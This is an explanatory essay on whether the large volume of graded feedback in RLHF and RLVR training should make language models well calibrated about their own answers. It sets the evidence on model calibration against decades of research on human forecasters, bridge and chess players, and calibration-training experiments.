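# Whether abundant outcome feedback should make AI models calibrated about their own work

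## The argument from volume of feedback

Calibration is the agreement between how confident a judge is and how often the judge is right. When a calibrated judge gives answers with 80% confidence, 80% of them are correct. Psychologists have studied calibration in people since at least the 1970s and have mostly found overconfidence. More recently, researchers have measured calibration in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models generate text by repeatedly sampling the next token (a word or a piece of one) from a probability distribution. A user who cannot check a model's answer has to decide how far to rely on it, and the model's own confidence is often the only estimate available.

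Models' estimates of their own accuracy tend to be too high. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on question sets ranging from science trivia to law-school logic problems. On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their chosen answers and were right 79% of the time.

That error is modest by human standards, but it seems odd given how these models are trained. A pretrained model has learned only to predict text. Developers then train it further, partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts, a grader assigns each one a reward, and an update makes well-rewarded attempts more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the grader is a reward model, a second model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards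 (RLVR), it is an automatic check of correctness, such as a comparison with a known answer. With either method, a model's work is graded more times than any student's ever will be.

### The argument and the observation against it

One would expect so much marking to produce good self-assessment. In its strongest form the argument runs:

1. People become calibrated about a kind of judgement when they get quick and clear feedback on it.
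2. Language models get far more feedback than any person, and it arrives at once, attempt by attempt, under a fixed criterion.
3. So language models should be calibrated about their own work, and better calibrated than people.

The first premise has respectable support. In *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, Plous writes that expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and US National Weather Service forecasters get regular feedback and show little or no overconfidence. He also mentions an experiment in which overconfident people improved after just 200 judgements with intensive feedback. The second premise is hard to dispute as a claim about quantity. Someone who forecasts rain once a day for thirty years collects about 11,000 outcomes. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used 20,000 questions, with a group of graded attempts at each, to train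 one small model for an academic experiment.

The feedback can also build on some calibration that models already have. *Language Models Mostly Know What They Know*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions when the questions were in the right format.

This argument is a natural inference rather than any particular author's thesis. The closest published claim is in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, where Steyvers and Peters (2025) list improvement in self-assessment through training as a similarity between people and models. They do not argue from volume, though, and the training they cite for models rewarded accurate communication of uncertainty, which ordinary reinforcement learning does not do. The step from the second premise to the conclusion therefore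 assumes, without saying so, that grades improve a model's calibration as observing each day's weather improves a forecaster's. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) gives some reason for caution about such parallels. It warns, based on its experiments, that methods for eliciting confidence from models should not presuppose human-like behaviour.

Models often become more overconfident during reinforcement learning, which counts against the conclusion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that training on human feedback made the answer probabilities of OpenAI's GPT-4 less calibrated. Damani and colleagues cite studies in which models that were initially well calibrated tended to become overconfident after reinforcement learning. In *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) tracked models during training on mathematics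 and found that as accuracy rose, the models' confidence became a steadily worse indicator of which answers were right.

This is only a tendency. In *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey of the field, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) regard the effect of post-training (whatever developers do to a model after pretraining) on self-assessment as not yet well established. Michael and colleagues found a result in the opposite direction. They asked models to guess a person's age at death from sex and current age, and to state the probability that the guess would be within a given number of years. Five "reasoning" models, which owe much of their skill to reinforcement learning, missed the true probabilities by 3.7 percentage points on average, while six ordinary chat models missed by 15.0. But this compares different products, and chat models have usually had some reinforcement learning too. The correct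 probability also follows from published life tables, so the task tests knowledge of mortality at least as much as a model's knowledge of its own errors.

Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study in which people lowered their confidence after doing a task and chatbots did not. The chatbots' experience came within a session, where nothing updates the model, so the study provides little evidence about what feedback in training can do.

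### Calibration and discrimination on ten answers

Self-assessment can go wrong through overconfidence, but also through poor discrimination. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. The table shows the confidence that three imaginary models assign to ten answers, seven right and three wrong.

| Answer | Outcome | Model A | Model B | Model C |
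|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 70% | 100% | 95% |
| 2 | right | 70% | 100% | 95% |
| 3 | right | 70% | 100% | 95% |
| 4 | right | 70% | 100% | 95% |
| 5 | right | 70% | 100% | 95% |
| 6 | right | 70% | 40% | 95% |
| 7 | right | 70% | 40% | 95% |
| 8 | wrong | 70% | 40% | 85% |
| 9 | wrong | 70% | 40% | 85% |
| 10 | wrong | 70% | 40% | 85% |
| **Mean confidence** | | 70% | 70% | 92% |
| **ECE** | | 0 | 0 | 0.29 |
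| **AUROC** | | 0.50 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| **Brier score** | | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Model A gives every answer 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which three answers to discard. Model B is also calibrated (all five answers at 100% are right, and two of the five at 40%), and its confidence levels help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Model C is badly overconfident, but anyone who noticed that its answers at 85% are wrong could sort its answers without a mistake. Plous gives a milder human example, in which a person is right 50%, 60% and 70% of the time when 70%, 80% and 90% confident. That person is overconfident by 20 points at every level but is still more accurate when more confident.

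Expected calibration error (ECE) puts a number on the first property. One sorts the answers into M bins by confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and hit rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · |hit rateₘ − mean confidenceₘ|

where nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and N the total. For Model C this gives 0.7 × |1.00 − 0.95| + 0.3 × |0 − 0.85| = 0.29. The absolute value hides the direction of the error, which is why Michael and colleagues also report plain overconfidence, mean confidence minus accuracy: 22 points for Model C.

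AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The ten answers form 7 × 3 = 21 such pairs. Model A ties on every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5. Model B gives the right answer higher confidence in 15 pairs and ties on 6, which makes 18 out of 21, or 0.86. Most researchers pool answers to different questions, so a model can score well just by telling hard questions from easy ones. Wang and colleagues instead compare only attempts at the same question.

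The Brier score is the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), averaged over answers, and lower is better. It reflects both calibration and discrimination, which makes it convenient for ranking models but bad for identifying their faults. Models A and C, for example, have almost the same score but opposite faults.

The Brier score is useful because it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best (lowest) when the reported probability equals the true one. Suppose an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports q. The expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², whose derivative with respect to q is 2(q − p), so the minimum lies at q = p. With p = 0.7, an honest report scores 0.21 on average and a report of 100% scores 0.30. Without the squares, the score is no longer proper. Under the absolute difference,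 the honest 70% scores 0.42 on average and a report of 100% scores only 0.30, so anyone trained on that score would learn to exaggerate. Small choices in the scoring formula can therefore determine what a learner gets from any amount of feedback.

A common degenerate case among trained models is attaching 100% confidence to every answer. Such a model's ECE and Brier score both equal its error rate, and its AUROC is 0.5. Its ECE therefore improves whenever it gets better at the task, even if its self-assessment does not. In the experiment by Damani and colleagues, RLVR lowered ECE on the training task from 0.53 to 0.37. Accuracy rose to 63.0%, the Brier score was also 0.37 and the AUROC was 0.50. A model with that accuracy would get the same scores by attaching 100% confidence to every answer, so the lower ECE is not evidence of better self-assessment.

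### Stated confidence and answer probability

The word "confidence" covers two quantities in this literature. Stated confidence is a probability or a phrase of certainty that the model writes out. Answer probability is the probability of the answer under the model's output distribution. Findings about one often get quoted as findings about the other.

A model's stated confidence is generated text, like the rest of its output. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that the model has learned how people express confidence but not how often they are right when they do. This seems a fair description of the default, though the paper is arguing for a different kind of model, and a model can learn to link its stated confidence to accuracy. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem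 and Smyth (2025) tested models whose stated confidence bunched at 85%, 90% and 95%. Training them directly on confidence targets improved both calibration and discrimination.

Answer probability is easy to measure on multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities of the letters A to D. For longer answers, researchers average over tokens. Wang and colleagues use perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, which can rank attempts but is not a probability of being right. They therefore measure only discrimination, and their result does not directly show whether a model is right 90% of the time when it states 90% confidence. Models that reason at length before answering are harder to assess this way because they have normally settled on an answer during the reasoning, so the tokens of the final answer have probabilities close to 1 whether it is right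 or wrong.

Within a single model, stated confidence and answer probability can differ in how well they distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On the same answers, the RLVR model just described had an AUROC of 0.50 (chance level) for stated confidence and 0.72 for answer probability, while both had an ECE of about 0.37. The model's output distribution therefore held some information about which answers were wrong, but its stated confidence reflected none of it.

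*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) lists the findings that RLHF chat models' stated confidence can be better calibrated than their output probabilities and that stated confidence is systematically too high. These findings are compatible, because stated confidence can be too high and still be better calibrated than the output probabilities. Timing also matters. *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?* has models estimate their chance of success before they attempt a programming task, which is a different judgement from assessing a finished solution.

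### One training episode

Before an RLHF episode, people compare pairs of answers, and developers fit the reward model to their choices. During the episode, the model receives a prompt, such as a question about whether two medicines interact, and samples an answer. The reward model takes the prompt and answer and returns one number. The update then raises the probability of answers that scored better than expected and lowers that of answers that scored worse. None of these steps requires anyone to look up whether the medicines interact.

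In this episode, the model's confidence report is part of the wording of its answer. "They certainly don't" and "I don't think they do, but check" are different answers, and the reward model may well score them differently. In that sense it does score confidence, but against predicted preference rather than the outcome. Steyvers and Peters suggest that people's bias against answers containing uncertainty may be one reason models so seldom express any.

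In RLVR the grade does depend on the outcome. Take a mathematics problem with a known answer and the common algorithm GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). The model samples a group of G attempts, each with its reasoning and a final answer. The checker compares each final answer with the reference and assigns a reward R of 1 or 0. GRPO then computes an advantage for each attempt, which is its reward relative to the rest of the group:

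Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, R_G)) / std(R₁, …, R_G)

If two of eight attempts are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update raises the probability of every token in the right attempts and lowers it for every token in the wrong ones, within limits that keep each step small. If all eight attempts are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the problem's rewards contribute nothing to that round's update.

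The mean of 0.25 is a rough estimate, from only eight attempts, of the model's hit rate on this problem, and so of the confidence a calibrated model should state. GRPO computes this mean for every problem and subtracts it from the reward for each attempt, but never compares it with a confidence the model has reported. Usually the model hasn't reported one. In the RLVR runs of Damani and colleagues, the training format had places for reasoning and an answer, and the prompt asked for a confidence only at evaluation. If a model had volunteered "95% sure" during training, the checker would not have scored it, and the update would have reinforced or discouraged those words along with the rest of the attempt.

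When a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, the next day's weather is evidence about that number, and the day after brings another forecast of the same kind. Neither episode tests a model's confidence in this way. We can therefore conclude little from the number of graded attempts without knowing what the grader scores (the answer, its wording or the confidence attached to it) and against what standard. We also need to know who or what does the grading, how often it errs, and which tasks the grades cover. A checker for mathematics problems, for example, can't grade an answer to a question about two medicines.

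## What feedback does for human calibration

Weather forecasters are the usual example of good human calibration, and a well-documented one. In 1965 the US National Weather Service began attaching a probability of precipitation to its public forecasts. "Precipitation" meant at least 0.01 inch at the official rain gauge, so each forecast had a definite outcome, although forecasters did not always keep to that definition (Murphy and Winkler, 1973, *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology*). In an experiment at the St. Louis office, forecasters had to choose from thirteen permitted probabilities (0, 2, 5 and 10%, then steps of ten), so they used the same few numbers repeatedly.

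Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, reviewed operational and experimental programmes in the United States and concluded that forecasters could give reliable (meaning calibrated) probabilities for rain and for daily maximum and minimum temperatures. Plous plots the same researchers' 1984 data next to physicians' estimates of the probability that a patient had pneumonia. The forecasters were almost perfectly calibrated, while most of the physicians' estimates were too high.

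Weather forecasters learn the outcome of every forecast. Some of them probably also saw summaries of their record, since a 1967 Weather Bureau memorandum by L. A. Hughes is about using a regional "verification printout" to improve rain probabilities. Outcome feedback tells a person, case by case, whether they were right, while calibration feedback shows them their hit rate at each level of confidence. Because some forecasters probably had both, we can't tell from their good record which of the two matters.

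Bridge is the other favourable case. In a 1987 study by Gideon Keren, players estimated after the bidding how likely the declarer was to make the contract, that is, to win at least as many tricks as promised. Expert players were almost perfectly calibrated and amateurs were overconfident. Bridge players rarely put such estimates into numbers, but Krawczyk and Wilamowski (2022) explain in *Calibration and incentives* that players lose points when they misjudge the odds. A contract is worth bidding only if it is likely enough to succeed, and the defenders can raise the penalty for failure if they expect the declarer to fail.

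Amateurs play under the same scoring and also see the result of every deal. Krawczyk and Wilamowski repeated Keren's procedure with 190 amateurs at four tournaments in Warsaw, collecting 2,318 predictions. Declarers made about 40% of the contracts that players had thought impossible or very unlikely, and only about 75% of those that players had thought certain or nearly so. Seeing results promptly had not made these players calibrated. The experts may have had more practice, or a talent for judging odds may have helped them become experts. Comparing the two groups can't separate these explanations.

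### Outcomes and tallies

In a training experiment, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), *Training for calibration*, had people make 200 probability assessments in each of 11 sessions, using general-knowledge questions with two possible answers. *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) reports that after each session the experimenters gave every participant a graph of their own calibration, along with measures such as the Brier score and overconfidence, and spent five to ten minutes discussing the feedback with them.

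The participants improved considerably, and almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. The remaining 2,000 assessments added little. A second experiment with only three sessions produced the same pattern. About a third of the participants used probabilities well on some tasks before any training, and Lichtenstein and Fischhoff could not explain why.

These participants were never told which of their answers were right, according to *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980), a follow-up by the same two psychologists. A trainee might have learned that 75% of her answers at 90% confidence were correct, but not which ones. So calibration feedback can improve people's calibration without any outcome feedback.

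*The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* (Benson and Önkal, 1992) compared outcome feedback with feedback on calibration and on discrimination. Participants forecast the results of 55 American college football games in each of four weekly sessions and received feedback before each of the last three. For one group, outcome feedback, a list of the previous week's predictions and probabilities beside the actual scores, had very little effect. Another group got calibration feedback, which improved their calibration and reduced their tendency to forecast too high. All of the improvement came between the second and third sessions. Participants who got feedback on their discrimination did about as well as those who got only outcome feedback.

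Why should a list of outcomes do so little? In principle it contains everything needed to work out the tally. Suppose that an assessor gives event i the probability pᵢ after seeing the outcomes of all earlier events, and let xᵢ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Given what the assessor knows at that point, the expected value of xᵢ − pᵢ is zero. This holds for every event in the sequence, so the expected value of the sum

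Σᵢ (xᵢ − pᵢ), taken over all events to which the assessor gives 80%,

is also zero. The assessor should expect 80% of those events to happen. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, state the general result: an assessor who knows all previous outcomes should always expect to be calibrated. Without outcome feedback, on a set of events that the assessor regards as interchangeable, the same expectation holds only if the assessor also regards them as independent.

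This result describes what a consistent reasoner expects, and such a reasoner can still be wrong. It also assumes that the reasoner uses the whole record. Someone whose "80%" predictions had come true only 60% of the time would have to notice that and stop saying 80%. Most people don't keep such a record in their heads, and they can't judge their calibration from a single case, because a calibrated person who is 80% confident should be wrong one time in five. An experimenter who gives people a tally of their results keeps the record for them.

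Outcome feedback sometimes improves calibration even without a tally. Niu and Harvey (2022), in *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts*, find a rough pattern in earlier experiments. Feedback generally did not improve people's confidence judgements on unrelated general-knowledge questions or perceptual tasks, but it could reduce bias when all the questions were of one kind. For example, Winman and Juslin (1993) asked people which of two causes of death was more common in Sweden and told one group after each answer whether it was right. That group's overconfidence disappeared by the fourth of six blocks of questions, while a group without feedback stayed overconfident. Presumably people notice a repeated mistake more easily when the questions are alike. But the pattern has exceptions. When Subbotin had people compare the sizes of European capitals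 or countries, outcome feedback reduced underconfidence on easy questions but did not change overconfidence on hard ones.

Niu and Harvey asked participants to forecast inflation for real but anonymised countries. Telling them the actual figures reduced both their overconfidence and their tendency to forecast too high. The improvement lasted after the feedback stopped, so they had learned something and weren't just trying harder while being checked. But more outcome feedback did not make the effect larger. Feedback after every judgement also made the forecasts more erratic, which cancelled the gain in overall accuracy from the lower bias.

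Outcome feedback does sometimes improve people's calibration. *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (Kelly and Mandel, 2024) lists several studies in which it helped, including one in which adding a summary of performance gave no further benefit. But in the experiments that varied the amount of feedback, people gained little from more of it once they had learned the direction of their error. This is a difficulty for the argument that abundant feedback should produce good calibration.

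### Lower confidence without better discrimination

Feedback can improve calibration without improving discrimination. Stone and Opel tested this with questions about art history. One group received performance feedback, meaning information about how accurate their judgements were in general, such as whether they were overconfident. This reduced their overconfidence but did not improve their discrimination. Another group received what Stone and Opel call environmental feedback, in this case teaching about art history, which improved their discrimination but made them more overconfident.

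The second result has a well-known precedent. In a 1965 experiment that Plous recounts, Stuart Oskamp gave 32 psychologists and students a patient's case history in four instalments and asked the same questions after each. After the first instalment, they were right 26% of the time and their average confidence was 33%. Their confidence rose with each further instalment, but their accuracy did not improve significantly, and by the end more than 90% were overconfident. Stone and Opel's participants, unlike Oskamp's, gained skill from their lessons, but in both studies learning about the subject raised people's confidence more than their accuracy.

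Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's follow-up shows most clearly what calibration feedback changes. They gave 500 questions to people trained three months to a year earlier, to untrained people, and to eight people familiar with calibration research, including themselves. A typical question was which of two cities had the larger population.

| | Untrained (12 people) | Trained (15) | Familiar with the research (8) |
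|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 68.4% | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| Mean confidence minus accuracy | +5.7 points | −2.9 points | −6.8 points |
| Share of answers given 100% confidence | 22.4% | 9.6% | 7.7% |
| Hit rate on those answers | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Sensitivity to difficulty (ideal: 1) | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The trained group had the best calibration, and its members had mostly stopped claiming certainty when they were wrong. All eight researchers were underconfident, because they knew that people tend to be overconfident and they had overcorrected.

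The last row is less encouraging for the training. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff divided the questions into an easy half and a hard half, using an objective measure (the ratio between the two populations, distances or dates in the question). They then computed

sensitivity = (mean confidence on easy − mean confidence on hard) / (hit rate on easy − hit rate on hard).

Across all participants, hit rates were 81.4% on the easy questions and 57.8% on the hard ones, a gap of about 24 points. With a sensitivity of 0.30, a trainee's confidence would differ by only about 7 points between the two sets. The trainees had learned to be less confident in general, but they were no better than untrained people at telling easy questions from hard ones.

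Such a correction is right only for questions about as hard as the training questions. The trainees had answered 67% correctly in their last training session and scored almost the same on this test. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff concede that the trained group may have been lucky to get a test of suitable difficulty. They estimate that untrained people would look best calibrated on a test where they got about 78% right, and the trained group on one where they got about 63% right. The original training also brought modest improvement on several related tasks and none on two others. A learned reduction in confidence would explain some of these results, though the experiments don't establish that it was the cause.

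Kelly and Mandel found a similar shift in 70 Canadian intelligence analysts who took a commercial calibration course lasting three to four hours. The course combined instruction with repeated tests, followed by outcome feedback and a comparison of participants' expected and actual scores. Before and after the course, the analysts judged 20 true-or-false statements about city populations and gave their confidence in each answer. They also gave 20 population ranges, aiming to be 90% sure that each contained the true figure.

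The analysts' ranges were too narrow before the course and better calibrated afterwards. On the true-or-false questions, however, they were already underconfident, and the course made them more so. Improvement on one task was not correlated with improvement on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the training lowered the analysts' confidence without improving their ability to monitor their own accuracy. The analysts may have become less confident partly because the course told them to start with extremely wide ranges.

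### Years of practice in chess and geopolitics

Tournament chess players get a career's worth of feedback, far more than people got in any of these experiments. Every rated player has a public Elo rating that rises and falls with their results. The Psychological Science article *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* covers 3,388 rated players from 22 countries. On average, they had played in tournaments for 18.8 years and put their true ability 89 points above their ratings.

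In the Elo system, a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. For d = 89, E is about 0.63. The average player was in effect claiming to be able to take about five points out of eight from someone with the same rating. Some of them may have meant that they were improving and that their ratings had yet to catch up. But a year later only 11.3% of the overconfident players had reached the rating they had claimed.

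This shows that nearly two decades of clear, public results can leave a flattering self-estimate in place. But the belief is about general skill, so it doesn't show that the same players would give poor probabilities for particular games, and the top-rated players were calibrated even about their skill. After each game, the usual update changes a player's rating in proportion to the difference between the actual score and E, which is predicted from the two players' ratings. A player's private opinion of his own strength never enters the calculation, and he loses no points for holding it. Likewise, GRPO doesn't use a model's stated confidence in its calculation or penalize the model for it.

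Forecasters were much better calibrated in a tournament that did score probabilities. The US government's Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) had five research groups forecast world events and scored their forecasts with the Brier score. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analyses the winning group's data, which cover 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions over three years. The forecasters were overconfident by only 3 percentage points on average, and training and teamwork together reduced this to 1 point.

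An hour of training halved overconfidence over the following year. The training encouraged forecasters to consider how often similar events had happened, average several opinions and use statistical models where they could. It also warned them about both overconfidence and excessive caution. Most of that is advice, which suggests that people can learn some calibration without making the mistakes first. *Developing expert political judgment*, on geopolitical forecasting, found that practice and cognitive ability both contributed to accuracy, largely independently of each other.

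Moore and colleagues contrast the tournament's forecasters with the political experts Philip Tetlock had surveyed earlier, who were persistently overconfident. Those experts lacked timely and unambiguous feedback, but they also lacked training in probability, practice and any reward for accuracy. The tournament improved all of these conditions at once, so its good results can't be attributed to feedback alone.

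### Reasons to shade a forecast

A reward for accuracy seems to do little by itself. Krawczyk and Wilamowski also tested whether paying their bridge players for accuracy improved their forecasts. At two of the tournaments, three randomly chosen participants received a flat 100 złoty (about 23 euros). At the other two, the three chosen participants received between 0 and 200 złoty, depending on their Brier scores. Forecasts were no better at the tournaments where payment depended on accuracy. This was a weak test, because the sums were small and the players heard few details of the scoring.

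An older experiment by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, which Plous describes, also suggests that people's overconfidence is sincere. They offered 19 people real bets on answers that those people had rated at odds of 50 to 1 or better. Thirteen accepted, although they were wrong on 12% of such answers. At odds of 50 to 1, they should have been wrong on about 2%. People who don't know how often they are wrong can't correct their confidence just because money is at stake.

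Even forecasters who know the right probability can give poor forecasts if they have an incentive to say something other than what they believe. Murphy and Winkler (1974), in *Probability Forecasts*, surveyed National Weather Service forecasters by mail and received 689 replies. About half of the forecasters were influenced by how they thought the public would interpret a rain probability. This led some to move their forecasts towards a plain yes or no, and others towards the usual frequency of rain for the place and season. The damage was presumably small, since these adjustments went in both directions and the service's forecasts were well calibrated overall.

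Intelligence analysts have a stronger motive to understate their confidence. Kelly and Mandel note that analysts may water down their assessments to avoid blame. They cite an analysis of more than 2,000 real intelligence forecasts in which the analysts were underconfident, and related work that found underconfidence was greatest where accountability pressure was likely to be highest. However, analysts also get little timely feedback, so we can't tell from their underconfidence how the same motive would affect people who get plenty of feedback.

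The first premise of the argument from volume is therefore true only in a narrower form. Quick, clear feedback helps people if they commit to a probability, or stake points on one as bridge players do, can find out how often they are right at that level of confidence, and gain nothing by misreporting it. The evidence for these conditions is uneven. The training experiments directly support giving people a tally of how often they are right at each level of confidence, which requires explicit probabilities. The case for honest incentives rests mostly on comparisons between professions. Rewarding a model only for correctness neither requires it to commit to a probability nor provides such a tally. The nearest equivalent of calibration feedback for a model would be a reward that scores its stated confidence.

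## Calibration before and after reinforcement learning

Pretraining also provides outcome feedback, because the model gives each token of the training text a probability before being updated on it. More of this feedback seems to improve calibration. In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied Pythia, a family of research models with public checkpoints from all stages of training. Pythia's ECE on ordinary text fell early and then stayed low. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, its ECE kept falling until the last checkpoint, where it rose, while its accuracy stayed close to chance.

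Before reinforcement learning, therefore, a model's answer probabilities give some information about whether its answers are correct. It is less clear whether its stated confidence does too, and the evidence on the two needs separate treatment.

### Answer probabilities before and after RLHF

The best-known comparison is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On a subset of MMLU, the pretrained GPT-4's probabilities for options A to D had an ECE of 0.007, which is close to perfect. After post-training, the ECE was 0.074, ten times as large but still an average gap of only about 7 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. Both versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exams OpenAI tried, so a loss of ability doesn't explain the change.

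Anthropic's researchers had seen the same problem a year earlier, and had found a simple remedy. In a quick experiment for *Language Models Mostly Know What They Know*, they tested models that had gone through RLHF for helpfulness and harmlessness, and found them very miscalibrated. They then changed the temperature T, a setting that flattens a probability distribution when it is above 1 and sharpens it when it is below 1. If option i has probability pᵢ, its adjusted probability is

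pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T).

Setting the temperature to T = 2.5 changes a model's probabilities from 97% for one option and 1% for each of three others to 68% and about 11% each. This setting largely corrected the model's calibration on three evaluations.

Changing the temperature never changes which option the model ranks first, so it can't add knowledge. A single setting could work on all three evaluations only because the models' overconfidence was fairly consistent. The RLHF models resembled the people in the calibration-training experiments in this respect, who mainly needed to be less confident in general. The Anthropic paper warns that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that changing the temperature can't fix.

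Some later models were harder to recalibrate. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports an ECE of 0.195 for a model after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preference data without a separate reward model. Adjusting the temperature lowered the ECE only to 0.113. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) predict a separate temperature for each token in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, because RLHF shifts calibration by varying amounts.

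Adjusting the temperature also does little to change how confident a model's wording sounds, so it is little help to users who read only the text. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) describes a test at maximum temperature in which models still preferred phrases that strengthen a claim to phrases that weaken it.

### Instruction tuning or RLHF

In most of these comparisons, the model is tested before and after post-training as a whole. RLHF normally follows instruction tuning, which is supervised training on examples of instructions and good responses, so either stage could have made calibration worse.

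Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, blame RLHF, which they found generally worsened the calibration of answer probabilities in Llama-2-70B, an openly available model from Meta. Zhu and colleagues disagree. They applied instruction tuning and then RLHF to LLaMA-7B, an earlier and smaller Meta model, and measured ECE after each stage on ordinary text, facts from Wikipedia and MMLU. Instruction tuning generally made calibration worse, and in almost all their runs longer tuning did more harm. RLHF caused no significant further harm, even after three passes through the data.

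How much instruction tuning harmed calibration depended on the examples. Those that an OpenAI model had generated from 175 seed tasks did the most harm, and conversations written by volunteers did less. On MMLU, one pass through the volunteers' conversations left the model better calibrated than the original, but further passes made its calibration worse. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the generated examples were too alike. More training on a small, uniform set of examples therefore worsened calibration, whereas more training on varied text improved it.

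Their result for RLHF is weaker evidence because they used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of additional ones. In their own instruction-tuning runs with LoRA, calibration deteriorated very little with further passes, often by around 0.001. RLHF may have looked harmless for the same reason. The RLHF training also started from a model that full instruction tuning had already damaged, and it used GPT-4's rankings instead of people's preferences.

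*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) provides contrary evidence from three versions of Mistral-7B: the pretrained model, one with instruction tuning, and one with both instruction tuning and DPO. Only the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated. DPO is not strictly reinforcement learning, since the model doesn't sample new attempts during training, but it optimises for preference. The safest reading is that post-training as a whole often makes answer probabilities less calibrated, and that each stage's contribution varies with the data and the method. We can't determine each stage's contribution for GPT-4 from the published figures.

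### Stated confidence after RLHF

Many companies don't reveal their models' token probabilities, so Tian and colleagues looked for a substitute. They asked five RLHF models factual questions and compared two measures of confidence. For answer probability, they sampled ten answers to each question and used the share that matched the most common answer. For stated confidence, they asked the model for a guess and the probability that it was right. The table shows the ECE of each measure on trivia questions (TriviaQA), science exam questions (SciQ) and questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). The paper's definition of ECE may square the gaps between confidence and accuracy, so it is best to compare these figures only with each other.

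| Model | TriviaQA: answer / stated | SciQ: answer / stated | TruthfulQA: answer / stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.140 / 0.068 | 0.256 / 0.234 | 0.451 / 0.389 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 / 0.024 | 0.219 / 0.201 | 0.445 / 0.350 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 / 0.049 | 0.216 / 0.265 | 0.432 / 0.440 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 / 0.072 | 0.181 / 0.204 | 0.409 / 0.345 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.151 / 0.071 | 0.266 / 0.196 | 0.405 / 0.386 |

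Stated confidence was better calibrated in 12 of the 15 comparisons, but many of the gains were small. Asking for several guesses, each with a probability, helped more. With four guesses, GPT-4's ECE on the science questions fell from 0.201 to 0.056. The idea came from psychology, where considering alternatives reduces people's overconfidence.

Better calibration did not always come with better discrimination. Llama-2-70B-Chat's stated confidence had a lower ECE than its answer probability on all three sets, but on the trivia and science questions it was less useful for deciding which answers to keep.

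Tian and colleagues did not compare stated confidence before and after RLHF. We can therefore use their result to decide which measure to trust in a finished model, but not to judge whether RLHF improved or worsened the accuracy of the model's stated confidence.

### A correctness reward applied to a pretrained model

The RLVR experiment by Damani and colleagues does provide that comparison for a correctness-only reward. They started from the pretrained version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and trained it on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would sometimes lack the evidence. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and six other question sets.

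| | HotpotQA: pretrained | HotpotQA: after RLVR | Other tasks: pretrained | Other tasks: after RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | 39.7% | 63.0% | 53.3% | 53.9% |
| **ECE of stated confidence** | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| **Brier score** | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| **AUROC** | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| **ECE if confidence were always 100%** | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

Measured by ECE alone, RLVR improved calibration on the training task and worsened it on the other tasks. But after RLVR, the model's ECE on both HotpotQA and the other tasks was the same as if it had always claimed certainty.

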